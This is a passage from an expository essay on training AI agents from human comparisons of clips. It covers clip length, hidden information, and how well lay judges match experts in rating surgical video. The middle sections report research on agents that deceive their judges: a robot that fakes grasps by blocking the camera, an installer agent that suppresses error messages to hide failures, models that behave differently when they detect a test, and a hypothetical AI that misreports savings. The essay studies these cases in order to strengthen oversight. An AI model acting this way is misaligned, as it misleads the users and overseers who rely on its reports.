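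### Why no fixed length is always enough

Longer clips can show more consequences, but Knox and colleagues prove that no fixed length is enough for every task if the judge goes by partial return and never makes a random error. For any length, they construct a task in which the judge's answers are not enough to identify the best policy, even if the judge compares every possible pair of clips.

In a simplified version of their construction, an agent stands at a fork. One way is an exit that ends the task immediately with a penalty of 10. The other is a corridor that also ends the task, but takes several steps with equal penalties. The corridor is always one step longer than the clips.

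| Steps in a clip | Steps in the corridor | Cost per corridor step | Total cost of the corridor | Best choice | Highest corridor cost in one clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Corridor | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 12 | Exit | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 9 | Corridor | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 | Exit | 8 |
| 25 | 26 | 0.38 | 9.88 | Corridor | 9.50 |
| 25 | 26 | 0.39 | 10.14 | Exit | 9.75 |

With one-step clips, the judge compares a corridor step that has a penalty of 4 or 6 with an exit that has a penalty of 10, and prefers the corridor step either way. The judge gives the same answers in both versions of the task, although the best choice is different. Two-step clips would settle this case, but a three-step corridor would then cause the same problem. The last two rows show the problem for clips as long as those from the Atari games.

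Random errors change the result, because a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry formula prefers the worse clip more often when the two clips are close in value. In the one-step case, this judge would choose the exit 0.2% of the time if the penalty for a corridor step is 4, and 1.8% of the time if it is 6. A researcher could estimate the penalty from how often these errors occur, but would need hundreds of answers about the same choice. If 10% of answers are also random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the rates become 5.2% and 6.6%, which are even harder to tell apart.

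If the judge compares clips by regret, any clip length is enough in theory. A clip made up entirely of best actions has zero regret and every other clip has more, so unlimited comparisons would identify the best actions. But to assess regret at the fork, the judge must already know how long the corridor is, because a one-step clip does not show it.

One ambiguity remains even if the judge makes random errors. Under partial return, comparisons cannot fix the absolute level of reward, so they cannot distinguish a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 from one where each step gives +1. The robot should go straight to the goal in the first grid but avoid it for ever in the second, because reaching it ends the task and stops the rewards. In Knox and colleagues' own experiments with tasks of this kind, partial return did extremely badly until they added a workaround. The 2017 experiments did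 not have the problem, because the researchers had made every episode appear to the agent to have a fixed length or no end. Knox and colleagues suggest that this weakness may partly explain why fixing the length is so common.

### What gets lost

**Delayed consequences.** A clip can end before the consequences of the behaviour it shows, as with the car that crashes after its clip ends, and sometimes this makes the worse behaviour look better. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), one of the researchers compared videos of a simulated spacecraft trying to land. This researcher preferred a quick crash to hovering followed by an inevitable crash, because the quick crash used less fuel. In a clip that ended before either crash, the hovering would probably look like careful flying.

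**Dependence on earlier events.** An office robot should not wipe a desk with a cloth it has just used on the toilet, but a judge who sees only the desk will approve. Even a judge who knew about the toilet could not easily teach the 2017 reward model to penalise this, because the model scored each step from the current observation and action, or from the last four observations in the Atari games. If the cloth looked clean, the model would have to give the same reward whatever the robot had done a minute earlier. Christiano and colleagues mention that a reward model with a memory could use the whole sequence of observations, but they did not use one. A memory would help the model account for earlier events, but the judge would still have to know about them.

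Two randomly chosen clips may show different stages of a task, which makes them hard to compare. To open a window, for example, a robot arm has to grasp the handle and then pull it. If one clip shows a neat approach to the handle and the other shows a clumsy pull, it is not obvious which is better. *STAIR* reports an experiment in which labellers compared 20-step clips from recordings of an expert policy opening a window. Asked to choose the clip that did more to achieve the task, they clearly favoured clips from later in the recordings. Since every clip showed expert behaviour, they were mostly choosing a stage rather than better behaviour.

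This result does not fit the regret model well. An expert's actions have little or no regret at any stage, so people who judged purely by regret would have had no reason to prefer the later clips. The question may have encouraged people to give credit for being close to the goal. People seem to take into account what lies outside the clip without always separating the agent's actions from its situation. The 2017 instruction to ignore lives and levels was probably meant to prevent this.

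Answers of this kind are correct but teach the agent little. An agent that learns that pulling the handle is better than reaching for it still doesn't know how to reach. The researchers illustrate the problem with an artificial task of 100 stages, with five possible actions in each. These 500 actions can be paired in 124,750 ways, but only 1,000 of the pairs come from the same stage. The agent needs to know which action is best at each stage, and a random pair is very unlikely to address this directly. In the worst case, if people's preference for some stages outweighs everything else, the number of extra comparisons needed grows with the square of the number of stages.

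*STAIR* proposes selecting pairs of clips from similar stages. The method estimates how close two clips are by how readily the agent's current policy gets from the states in one to those in the other, so nobody has to define the stages by hand. The table compares STAIR's success rates at opening a door with those of PEBBLE, an established method for learning from clip comparisons.

| Comparisons | STAIR | PEBBLE |
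|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52% | 20% |
| 2,000 | 78% | 29% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 93% |

The results with 500 comparisons varied a great deal between runs. A program gave all the answers by comparing total rewards, so the improvement must come from more informative pairs rather than from sparing people confusing choices. STAIR also beat PEBBLE on walking and running tasks that have no clear stages, and the researchers think it may have helped there by introducing comparisons in a convenient order. That could also explain some of its advantage at opening doors. In a separate check, human labellers more often judged the two clips to be from the same stage when STAIR had selected them, which should make the clips easier to compare.

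Some properties of an agent's behaviour are visible only across many episodes. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action that scores 0 and a gamble with an even chance of winning or losing, where a loss scores −10. If a win scores 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it, but if a win scores 9, the average is −0.5 and the agent should decline. In both cases, a judge who looks at outcomes prefers a win to the safe action and the safe action to a loss, so these preferences do not show whether the agent should gamble.

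Watching the whole episode does not help, because it still contains only one outcome. The judge needs to see many episodes, or else know the odds and judge the decision instead of its result. To cover uncertain outcomes, Knox and colleagues therefore define regret using the average result of an action:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the total reward to expect from taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. By this measure, a good gamble that loses has a regret of zero. They suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the design of the screen can influence which they do. A judge who sees a driver jump a red light and get across safely may well need such a reminder. The difficulty is greatest with rare accidents, which hardly any clip or episode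 will contain.

### Judging whole trajectories

An alternative is to show the judge everything the agent did. This removes the disagreement between partial return and regret in an important case, when two recordings start in the same state, both run until the task ends, and every action has only one possible outcome. Both recordings then have the same value at the start and a value of zero at the end, because there is nothing left to earn, so the difference in regret is exactly the difference in partial return. The judge also doesn't have to predict what happens next, because the recording shows whether the robot reached its goal or the car hit the wall. This could help a novice considerably.

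However, whole recordings take a long time to watch. Muslimani and colleagues ran their driving experiments in *Gran Turismo 7*, a realistic racing simulator, on a track where a lap takes about four and a half minutes. Watching two three-lap races one after the other would take about 27 minutes. A contractor in the 2017 experiments who took four seconds per choice would have compared about 400 pairs of clips in that time. Christiano and colleagues report that their experiments needed about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier research in which people judged whole trajectories on simpler tasks, but less than ten times as much human time.

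The other drawback is harder credit assignment. A preference between two races doesn't indicate which of several thousand steps made one better than the other. If the better driver also braked too late at one corner, the late braking gets some of the credit until other comparisons correct the error. The 2017 finding that longer clips were less helpful per frame fits this explanation, though the researchers did not test it. Neighbouring frames are also so similar that extra ones add little, which could explain the finding too.

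Spreading some of the credit across a short clip can be useful. In 2017, robots that Christiano and colleagues trained with 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward. Over a whole race, the same process would credit a lot of behaviour that had nothing to do with the result.

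People who know the task can make credit assignment easier by deciding in advance what the reward may depend on. In one *Gran Turismo* experiment, Muslimani and colleagues had experts rank videos of three-lap races from most aggressive to most timid. The 118 resulting preferences had to determine only two numbers, the weights for overtaking and for collisions, because the researchers fixed the rest of the reward. This was enough to produce very different driving styles with the researchers' own fitting method, where the aggressive agents averaged about 24 collisions per race and the timid ones averaged one. Whole races also show driving style in a way that short clips tend not to, because one collision in two seconds is not enough to tell whether a driver is aggressive.

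The results were weaker when more of the reward had to be learned from preferences. For the simulated spacecraft, eight weights were fitted to 148 comparisons. The resulting agents landed on the pad 70% or 50% of the time, depending on the fitting method, while agents trained on the simulator's built-in reward always did. In another test, a neural network learned the whole reward for the hopping robot from preferences derived from people's ratings of recorded trajectories. Agents trained on this learned reward scored about 1,000 on average, compared with 2,540 for agents trained on the true reward.

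In 2017, by contrast, 700 comparisons of clips were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning on a version of the same robot. But the two experiments differed in how they collected feedback as well as in length. The 2017 judges kept giving feedback as the agent improved, while Muslimani and colleagues used ratings that another team had already collected, only about 120 from each person. The contrast therefore doesn't prove that whole trajectories are worse to learn from, but it does suggest that showing judges the whole trajectory is not enough to make the reward easy to learn.

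Muslimani and colleagues tested how well parts of a *Gran Turismo* drive could stand in for the whole. They started with preferences between whole drives of 2,040 to 12,407 steps, then cut segments of 50 to 1,000 steps from those drives. Segments of 500 steps or more gave results comparable to whole drives, while shorter ones matched the preferences less well. Five hundred steps is only 4% to 25% of a drive, depending on its length, but it is 20 times as long as a 25-step Atari clip.

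Each segment in this test inherited the preference for the drive it came from, and nobody judged the segments separately. The test therefore measures how closely a part resembles the whole, not whether a person could judge the part correctly. Driving is also fairly uniform, and a driver who is fast on one part of the track is probably fast on the next. A clip covering the same fraction of an office robot's day could easily miss the minute when the robot threw away the phone.

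The right clip length therefore depends on how long an action takes to show its consequences, and on how much of them the judge can foresee. Estimating either requires knowing the task. A practical compromise would be to train on clips and have a judge watch a few complete runs during training. These would be too few to train an agent, but they may be enough to show that the clips regularly end too soon.

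## Behaviour that the judge cannot see

Even a judge who watches a complete run sees it only from the camera's position. The third premise is that this view shows what matters. If it doesn't, a longer recording from the same camera may not help.

### A faked grasp and an invisible force

OpenAI's 2017 post describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. Instead, it learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. Because a flat picture contains little information about depth, a gripper in front of an object can look much like one around it. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to judge.

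If judges prefer clips in which the gripper happens to block the camera's view of the object, training makes the robot adopt that position more often, even if it has no knowledge of cameras. The error is systematic because all the judges see the same picture.

The other case concerns torques, the turning forces at a robot's joints. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large torques because judges can't see them on video. No agent exploited this, but if the researchers had kept the penalty, the judges could not have taught it, except where large torques made the movement look jerky. The reward model received the torques as input, since they are the robot's actions, but it had no answers that depended on them to learn from. A robot trained this way could strain its motors at every step and still be preferred in comparisons.

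Removing the penalty made the comparison between human labels and the true score fairer, but it also means that the good results on the robot tasks are little evidence of how well the method works when something important is hidden from the judge.

### What the judge believes happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of training on such judgements. The agent goes through a sequence of states $\vec s$, which has a true return $G(\vec s)$, the sum of its rewards. The judge sees only an observation $O(\vec s)$, such as a video or a log, and different sequences can produce the same observation. From what they see, the judge forms a belief $B$, which gives a probability to each sequence that might have occurred. The judge then values the observation at the average return under this belief:

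$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \sum_{\vec s\,'} B(\vec s\,' \mid O(\vec s))\, G(\vec s\,').$$

When comparing two recordings, the judge follows the same Bradley–Terry formula as before, but with these estimates in place of the true returns.

Suppose a grasp is worth 1 and no grasp is worth 0, and a judge who sees the gripper covering the ball is 80% sure that the robot is holding it. From that angle, a real grasp and a fake one both look worth 0.8, although the fake has a true return of 0. If the robot's real attempts succeed 70% of the time and the judge can see the failures, real attempts look worth 0.56 on average, which is less than the 0.8 for faking.

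The training program has no information about the judge's beliefs, so it fits the reward model as if the judge had seen everything. With enough comparisons, it learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$, up to a constant. The average true return of a policy $\pi$ is $J(\pi)$, and its average return as it looks to the judge is $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$. Training favours the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$.

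The gap between the two has two parts, overestimation error and underestimation error:

$$E^+(\vec s) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) - G(\vec s)), \qquad E^-(\vec s) = \max(0,\; G(\vec s) - G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)).$$

The fake grasp has an overestimation error of 0.8, and the real grasp has an underestimation error of 0.2. Averaging over everything a policy does gives $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$. Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two kinds of bad behaviour, each relative to a reference policy:

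- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher $\bar E^+$ than the reference policy and also a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$. It looks better, and the judge overestimates it more.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower $\bar E^-$ than the reference policy but also a lower $J$. The judge underestimates it less, but it does the job worse.

The gripper is a case of deceptive inflation. If the robot instead twisted its arm to give the camera a clear view, and lost its grip more often as a result, that would be overjustification. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student spending the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

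Their main theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Take a policy that is best by $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not by $J$, and compare it with one that is best by $J$ but not by $J_{\text{obs}}$. The first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from a simple identity:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi).$$

The trained policy looks better to the judge than the truly best policy, although it is worse. The judge must therefore overestimate the trained policy more than the best one, in which case it meets the definition of deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, in which case it meets the definition of overjustification.

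Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything or the judge to be careless. Being 80% sure may be reasonable for robots in general, but it is wrong for a robot that was rewarded in training for covering the ball. Lang and colleagues note that the problem would disappear if the judge knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly, but such a judge could give correct feedback without watching.

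### An example with numbers

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, a software agent installs the drivers for a graphics card and may then install CUDA, a package that needs them. The judge sees only a log. After installing the drivers, the agent has three options:

- It can stop, for a total return of 1.
- It can try to install CUDA openly. Success brings the total to 11 and failure brings it to −4, and the log shows either result.
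- It can try with an added command that suppresses error messages. Success again gives 11 and appears in the log. Failure gives −5, because the user dislikes hidden failures, and leaves the same log as stopping.

Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. If the log does not mention CUDA, the judge thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped or to have hidden a failure, and so values the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. A log that shows the failure gets −4, so the agent scores higher by hiding it.

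The table gives average returns for this case and a second one. In the second, the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, and the judge is 90% sure that a log that doesn't mention CUDA means a hidden failure.

| After the drivers, the agent | True return, 50% success | As judged, 50% suspicion | True return, 10% success | As judged, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
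| Tries openly | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Tries and hides errors | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the best policy is to try openly, but training selects the one that hides errors, which is an example of deceptive inflation. The hidden attempt fails half the time, and the judge then overestimates it by 3, so the average overestimation error is 1.5, compared with zero for trying openly.

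A more suspicious judge would prevent the agent from hiding failures. With these rewards, hiding a failure stops benefiting the agent once the judge is more than 83% sure that a log without CUDA means a hidden failure. If the user minded hidden failures more, so that a hidden failure was 10 points worse than an open one instead of 1 point worse, the threshold would fall to 33%.

But the judge's suspicion can also lower the true return, as the second case shows. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, because CUDA will probably fail. Stopping looks very bad to the judge, who suspects a hidden failure, so training selects the open attempt. The agent gives up 3.5 points of true return to show that it is hiding nothing, which is called overjustification. No level of suspicion would lead the agent to stop, because a hidden attempt produces either the same log as stopping or a visible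 success, and so looks better on average.

Lang and colleagues also trained reward models on a simulated judge's answers, varying the judge's suspicion and the penalty for hiding errors. The learned policy switched from hiding errors to trying openly exactly where the formula predicts. This confirms the algebra but doesn't show that people form beliefs this way. The researchers acknowledge that real judges do not compute expected returns, but expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

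### Which hidden facts could be recovered

The problem arises partly because the program treats the judge's answers as correct. If it were given information about what the judge believes on seeing each log, it could correct for some of the errors.

In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, a successful NumPy installation leaves nothing in the log, so it looks the same as skipping NumPy. The agent can also install it with detailed messages, which the user finds annoying. A quiet success is worth 5 more than skipping NumPy, a success with detailed messages 4 more, and a failure 1 less. The installation succeeds half the time.

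If the judge is 90% sure that a log with no messages means NumPy was installed quietly, ordinary training produces an agent that doesn't install NumPy but still gets credit for it. If the judge is only 10% sure, the agent installs NumPy with the detailed messages. In both cases, the best policy is to install NumPy without those messages.

A program that is given the judge's beliefs can calculate this. It starts with the value of installing Python and skipping NumPy. The judge can tell a failure with Python installed from a failure without it, so the difference between the values the judge assigns to them is the value of Python. The program adds this to the value of doing nothing. Suppose the 10% judge values a silent log at 0.5 more than this total. The program divides 0.5 by 10% to get 5, which is how much more a quiet success is worth than skipping NumPy.

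This approach can't solve the CUDA example. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the judge's answers can be used to infer only the average value of the two cases. Both cases have a true value of 11. If the judge thinks they are equally likely, values of 21 with suppression and 1 without would produce the same answers. An agent trained on those values would learn to suppress errors.

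In general, the answers cannot rule out a change $G'$ to the returns if it corresponds to some change in the rewards of individual states and averages to zero under every belief the judge might form:

$$\sum_{\vec s} B(\vec s \mid \vec o)\, G'(\vec s) = 0 \quad \text{for every observation } \vec o.$$

Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the answers determine the returns up to a constant, and a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the returns. If it contains other changes, more comparisons of the same kind do not help determine the returns.

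They tried the correction in four small simulations, two for each example. Ordinary training had failed in all four. Knowing the judge's beliefs led to the best policy in both NumPy simulations and in one of the two CUDA simulations. The theory predicts that ambiguity remains in the CUDA example, and the researchers attribute the one success there to luck.

By the same reasoning, a program could recover the value of a real grasp if some clips showed clearly whether the robot was holding the ball. The torque penalty is different because, if every clip leaves the judge with the same idea of the torques, the judge's answers don't depend on them. No model of the judge's beliefs can then recover what the judge would have thought of the torques.

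### Modelling what judges believe

Nobody who watches a robot assigns a probability to every possible sequence of its joint angles. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as "the hand is holding the ball". They assume that the true return of a trajectory $\xi$ is a weighted sum of its features, and that the judge scores an observation $o$ with the same weights but with the features they believe are present:

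$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\, R(\omega), \qquad G_O(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\, R(\omega).$$

Here $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ is how strongly feature $\omega$ is actually present, $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ is how strongly the judge believes it is present, and $R(\omega)$ is how much the judge likes it. If a judge approves of a clip because they believe the robot is holding the ball, a program given this information can reward holding the ball instead of covering it.

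Lang and Forré prove that a program given $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$, but not the weights, can still work out the true return from the judge's scores if the judge's beliefs are varied enough. They are varied enough if the features of every possible trajectory are a linear combination of the features the judge believes in for some set of observations. In practice, for each kind of problem that can occur, the judge must sometimes believe it is present.

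One of their examples concerns code with a security vulnerability. The judge can see all the code but doesn't understand it well enough to notice the flaw. The mathematics is the same as for a hidden fact. If the judge never notices a vulnerability in any of the samples, the scores are compatible with any weight for vulnerabilities, including a positive one. Adding one sample in which the judge notices the vulnerability solves the problem. Suppose this sample gets −3, while an otherwise equivalent sample with an unnoticed vulnerability gets 2. The weight for a vulnerability is then −5, and a program that has the information the judge missed can correct the 2 to −3.

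However, nobody has such a program. It needs a list of the features the judge cares about and information about what the judge believed about each clip. Beliefs differ from person to person, and judges' answers alone are not enough to determine both what they believe and what they want. For example, a judge who approves of the gripper covering the ball may think the gripper is holding it, or may not care whether it is.

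Lang and Forré accept that the exact model is unattainable and prove that a substitute is enough, provided it can represent everything the true model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from a large pretrained AI model, using its internal activations as the features, since there is some evidence that human concepts correspond to linear combinations of such activations. Developers would fit reward weights while the AI model is given only what the judge saw, then apply the same weights while it is given the full record. With the gripper, the video would appear to show a grasp, and the judge's approval would lead to a positive weight for grasping. The full record would contain the gripper's actual position, so a fake grasp would receive no reward.

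This requires the AI model to have the same blind spots as the judge when it reads what the judge saw. That is plausible where the information is missing, as with depth in a flat picture. Where the information is present, a capable model may notice things the judge does not. Lang and Forré suggest telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier and less capable version of it. They call the assumption that this can work their "most precarious" and report no experiments. The reward model would also have to read the full record, which they admit may be unrealistic in very complex environments. For now, this work is better at predicting which hidden facts cause trouble than at preventing that trouble.

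### Behaviour that changes under observation

A clip can show everything that happened and still mislead the judge if the agent behaves differently when nobody is judging it. The judge is then right about the clip but wrong about how the agent behaves the rest of the time, so modelling the judge's belief about the clip would not help.

The agents in the 2017 experiments had little opportunity to behave differently when judged. The program cut clips from ordinary training runs after they had taken place, so the agents could not detect which moments a judge would see. Tests of language models, however, often look unlike ordinary use, and the model may detect the difference.

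*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's GPT-5.2 engaged in metagaming, which roughly means reasoning about how a response will be tested or scored instead of about the task itself. The rate was 0.12% in real production traffic and between 0.84% and 76.0% in different groups of traditional tests, or about 7 to 630 times as high. On simulated production traffic, the rates for metagaming and two other measures of test awareness were all within 2.6 times the real ones.

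These figures measure whether a model recognises a test, not whether it then behaves differently. An experiment by Schoen and colleagues (2025), cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), provides some evidence that behaviour does change. Adding reasoning about being tested to a model's train of thought, or removing it, changed how often the model acted covertly. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model that detects a test may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because nothing it does in a simulation has real consequences. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, which makes counts based on its written reasoning unreliable.

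A test result can still be representative when the model recognises the test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. If an odd request makes the model suspect a test, the same request from a real user would probably make it suspicious too, and it would behave similarly. The problem is suspicion caused by details that occur only in the test, such as a fake company's empty file system.

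The best protection is probably to judge clips chosen at random from ordinary use after the fact, because the agent then has no cue about which moments will be judged. But judges would also see any harm only after it had happened, so developers still need tests before release. The figures for GPT-5.2 suggest that simulated traffic makes better tests.

### More cameras, logs and visual cues

The white lines were an easy fix. They put the missing information in the clip the judge was already watching, and judges probably needed little extra time for each answer. But someone first had to notice that the robot was not holding anything, which takes closer inspection than a contractor gives a clip.

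A second camera at the side would also have shown the gap between the gripper and the object, but each comparison would then involve four videos instead of two. At four seconds per answer, the 700 comparisons for a robot task take about 47 minutes. If the extra view doubled the time, they would take over an hour and a half, and the judge would also have to work out how the two views fit together. More cameras would leave less of the robot's behaviour out of view, but training would still reward any faults they missed.

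Lang and colleagues mention the compromise of combining many cheap judgements based on a partial view with a few expensive ones based on a full view. This fits the finding that judges need to recognise each kind of problem only some of the time. But mixing the answers may not be enough. Suppose judges compare real grasps with fake ones, call a tie in the 95% of cases where they have only the front view, and prefer the real grasp in the 5% where they can see everything. The reward model then learns that people prefer the real grasp 52.5% of the time, which under the basic Bradley–Terry formula is a difference in reward of only 0.1. If real grasps are harder to perform, the agent may well go on faking. The program would have to give the full-view answers more weight, or at least have a record of which view each judge had.

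Logs can record things that no camera shows, but the agent must not be able to edit them. In the CUDA example, the agent tampers with the log, and the solution is to record errors through a channel it cannot switch off. Lang and colleagues leave out the harder case in which the agent itself reports what it has done, such as an AI that manages somebody's savings and falsely tells them the savings are growing.

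Even a complete log helps only if somebody reads it. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies Lang and colleagues' theory to evaluators who lack the time or capacity to assess everything an agent did. A judge who skims a log of several thousand lines will miss an error on a skipped line, just as they would miss one the agent suppressed.

Torque would be easy to display, for instance as a gauge beside the video. But if a sensor can measure torque, the designer could instead subtract a penalty for it from the reward by formula, as the original robot tasks did, and leave the judges to compare what they can see. Somebody would then have to decide how large the penalty should be, which is the kind of choice that clip comparison was meant to avoid. With a gauge, the judges could make that choice through their answers, but they would have to know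 how much torque a knee joint can withstand and how much extra speed would justify the wear.

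## When the judge lacks the expert's knowledge

The fourth premise is that the judge understands what the view shows, be it a torque gauge or a robot's movements. The 2017 experiments were an easy test of this, because anyone can see whether a robot is running and the contractors' written guide explained much of the rest. A harder test would have laypeople and specialists judge the same recordings of skilled work that most people don't understand.

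Surgical researchers have tested for over a decade how well laypeople judge video of expert work. Many operations already involve a camera inside the patient, so recordings are easy to get, and researchers have asked people online to rate clips after a short introduction. The researchers did not use the ratings to train an agent, and the clips last minutes instead of seconds, but these studies are still the closest thing to a direct measurement of that ability.

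### What counts as matching the experts

Lay judges can agree with experts on how performances rank, on their scores, or on who passes, and agreement on one doesn't guarantee agreement on the others. In *Measuring to Improve*, Ghani, Miller and colleagues (2016) had 25 fellow surgeons and 680 laypeople rate 12 practising surgeons in Michigan from 76 clips of robot-assisted prostate removals. The two groups' scores for general skill had a correlation of 0.78, where 1 means that the scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means that they are unrelated. But the scores given by fellow surgeons ranged from 15.8 to 21.7, while those given by laypeople ranged only from 19.2 to 20.9. If the pass mark had been 18, for example, the fellow surgeons would have failed at least one person whom the laypeople would have passed.

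Clip comparison mainly needs the right order, so a crowd that bunches its scores together does little harm if it still prefers the better clip. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of $r$ means that they put two randomly chosen performances in the same order with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

A correlation of 0.78 gives 78% agreement, compared with 50% for guessing. Bunched scores would matter more for deciding whether a finished agent is good enough to use, because that decision is pass-or-fail.

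Experts do not agree perfectly either. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts each made 1,050 annotations of conversations, and they sometimes disagreed for good reasons. The paper therefore compares a crowd's agreement with the experts' median rating to the experts' agreement with one another, rather than treating the expert labels as the truth. By this standard, a crowd that agreed with surgeons at 0.6 would have done well if surgeons agreed with one another at 0.6, but badly if they agreed at 0.9.

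### Where crowds kept up with surgeons

Crowds are attractive because they are fast and cheap. Trainee surgeons need feedback, but those qualified to give it are usually busy operating. In *Crowd-sourced assessment of technical skills*, Holst, Kowalewski and colleagues (2015) had seven surgeons and 50 laypeople rate each of 12 videos. The surgeons took 14 days, while the laypeople, 600 in all, took less than five hours and earned 75 cents each, or $450 in total.

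Laypeople and experts gave similar ratings to videos of surgeons of varying experience closing the bladders of live pigs with a surgical robot. The laypeople's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the experts', enough to put about 90% of pairs of videos in the same order. The experts' agreement with one another was 0.89.

In another early experiment, *Crowd-sourced assessment of technical skills*, Deal, Lendvay and colleagues (2015) filmed seven surgical interns doing practice exercises in moving pegs, cutting precisely and tying knots. The ratings of 203 laypeople correlated highly with those of six surgeons on the teaching staff, although the surgeons' agreement with one another was only 0.55.

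*Crowdsourced assessment of surgical skills* (2022), a systematic review led by Rikke Groth Olsen, covers 32 studies. Most found a moderate to very strong correlation between laypeople's and experts' assessments, while six found a questionable correlation or none. The review concludes that crowds can give accurate feedback on practice exercises, simulations and live surgery.

### Where crowds failed

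Olsen's later experiments were much less encouraging. For *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*, Olsen, Konge and colleagues (2023) recruited 149 volunteers from a Danish panel of patients who help with research. The volunteers watched five-minute videos of surgeons removing a prostate on a simulator. Five of the surgeons were novices, five were experienced with surgical robots but had never done this operation, and five did it regularly. Each performed three parts of the operation, which made 45 videos.

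The volunteers had an explanation of the rating scale and an illustration of the anatomy. They scored each of five aspects of technique from 1 to 5, for a total between 5 and 25. Two experienced surgeons scored the same videos.

Agreement was 0.61 between the two surgeons and 0.29 among the volunteers. A volunteer's score differed from the surgeons' average by nearly six points. The surgeons' scores distinguished the novices from those who did the operation regularly, but the volunteers' scores did so for only one of the three parts. That was the only significant result in nine comparisons between groups, so it may have been due to chance.

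After each video, the volunteers also answered whether they would trust the doctor to perform robotic surgery on them. They said yes for 49% of the novices' videos and 52% of the videos in each of the more experienced groups. Answering this question takes no knowledge of a rating scale, so the scale cannot be the whole reason they failed.

Olsen and colleagues attribute part of the contrast with earlier results to the choice of surgeons. Many earlier studies compared complete beginners with experts, which makes the difference easy to see. The novices in the Danish study were urology residents who had already assisted at the operation and could have been next in line to learn it. A similar problem could arise in training agents. Early in training, one clip may show a robot standing and the other a robot on its back. Once the agent is fairly good, the clips are more alike, and a lay judge who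 did well at the start may no longer see which is better.

However, the amount of variation in skill doesn't explain everything. Ghani and colleagues also studied practising surgeons, and the crowd did quite well. Their expert raters had no standardised training, whereas Olsen's practised on other videos and discussed their scores until they agreed, so the two studies judged the crowd against different standards.

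Ketel, Klarenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy*, studied a harder operation, the removal of a cancerous oesophagus by keyhole surgery. They took recordings of eight real operations, averaging three and a half hours, and cut a clip of under ten minutes from each of eight phases. Two specialists and more than 30 laypeople rated each of the 64 clips on four aspects of technique, for a total of up to 20 points. The same specialists then assessed the full recordings with a detailed checklist designed for this operation.

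The laypeople reviewed over 330 hours of video in less than two days, while the nine specialists needed three and a half months for about 72 hours. Agreement between the two groups on individual clips was only 0.18, well below the researchers' minimum of 0.7. Both groups had an average score of 14.34, but the specialists' clip scores ranged from 7.5 to 19.5 and the laypeople's from 12.8 to 15.6. Averaging 30 people's scores always narrows the range somewhat, but the laypeople also tended to rate clips as average when the specialists considered them very good or very bad.

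When the researchers ranked the eight operations by total score, the groups agreed only on which was worst. In Michigan, too, the crowd and the surgeons agreed most consistently on the order of the lower-scoring surgeons. Laypeople may find it easier to recognise clumsy work than to tell competent work from excellent work. If so, they would be more useful for rejecting bad behaviour than for refining good behaviour.

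### Whether the clip or the rating scale was at fault

Ratings of a short clip might be inaccurate because the clip leaves out what matters or the rating scale measures the wrong things, rather than because of the judge. Giving experts the same clips and scale helps to separate these explanations.

Ketel and colleagues did this and found that the specialists' clip scores correlated at 0.76 with their own scores for the full recordings, while the laypeople's clip scores correlated at 0.19 with the specialists' full-recording scores. The table converts these and the earlier correlations into the approximate share of pairs that both sets of scores put in the same order.

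| What the study compared | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Holst and colleagues: laypeople and surgeons, operations on pigs | 0.95 | 90% |
| Ghani and colleagues: laypeople and surgeons, prostate operations | 0.78 | 78% |
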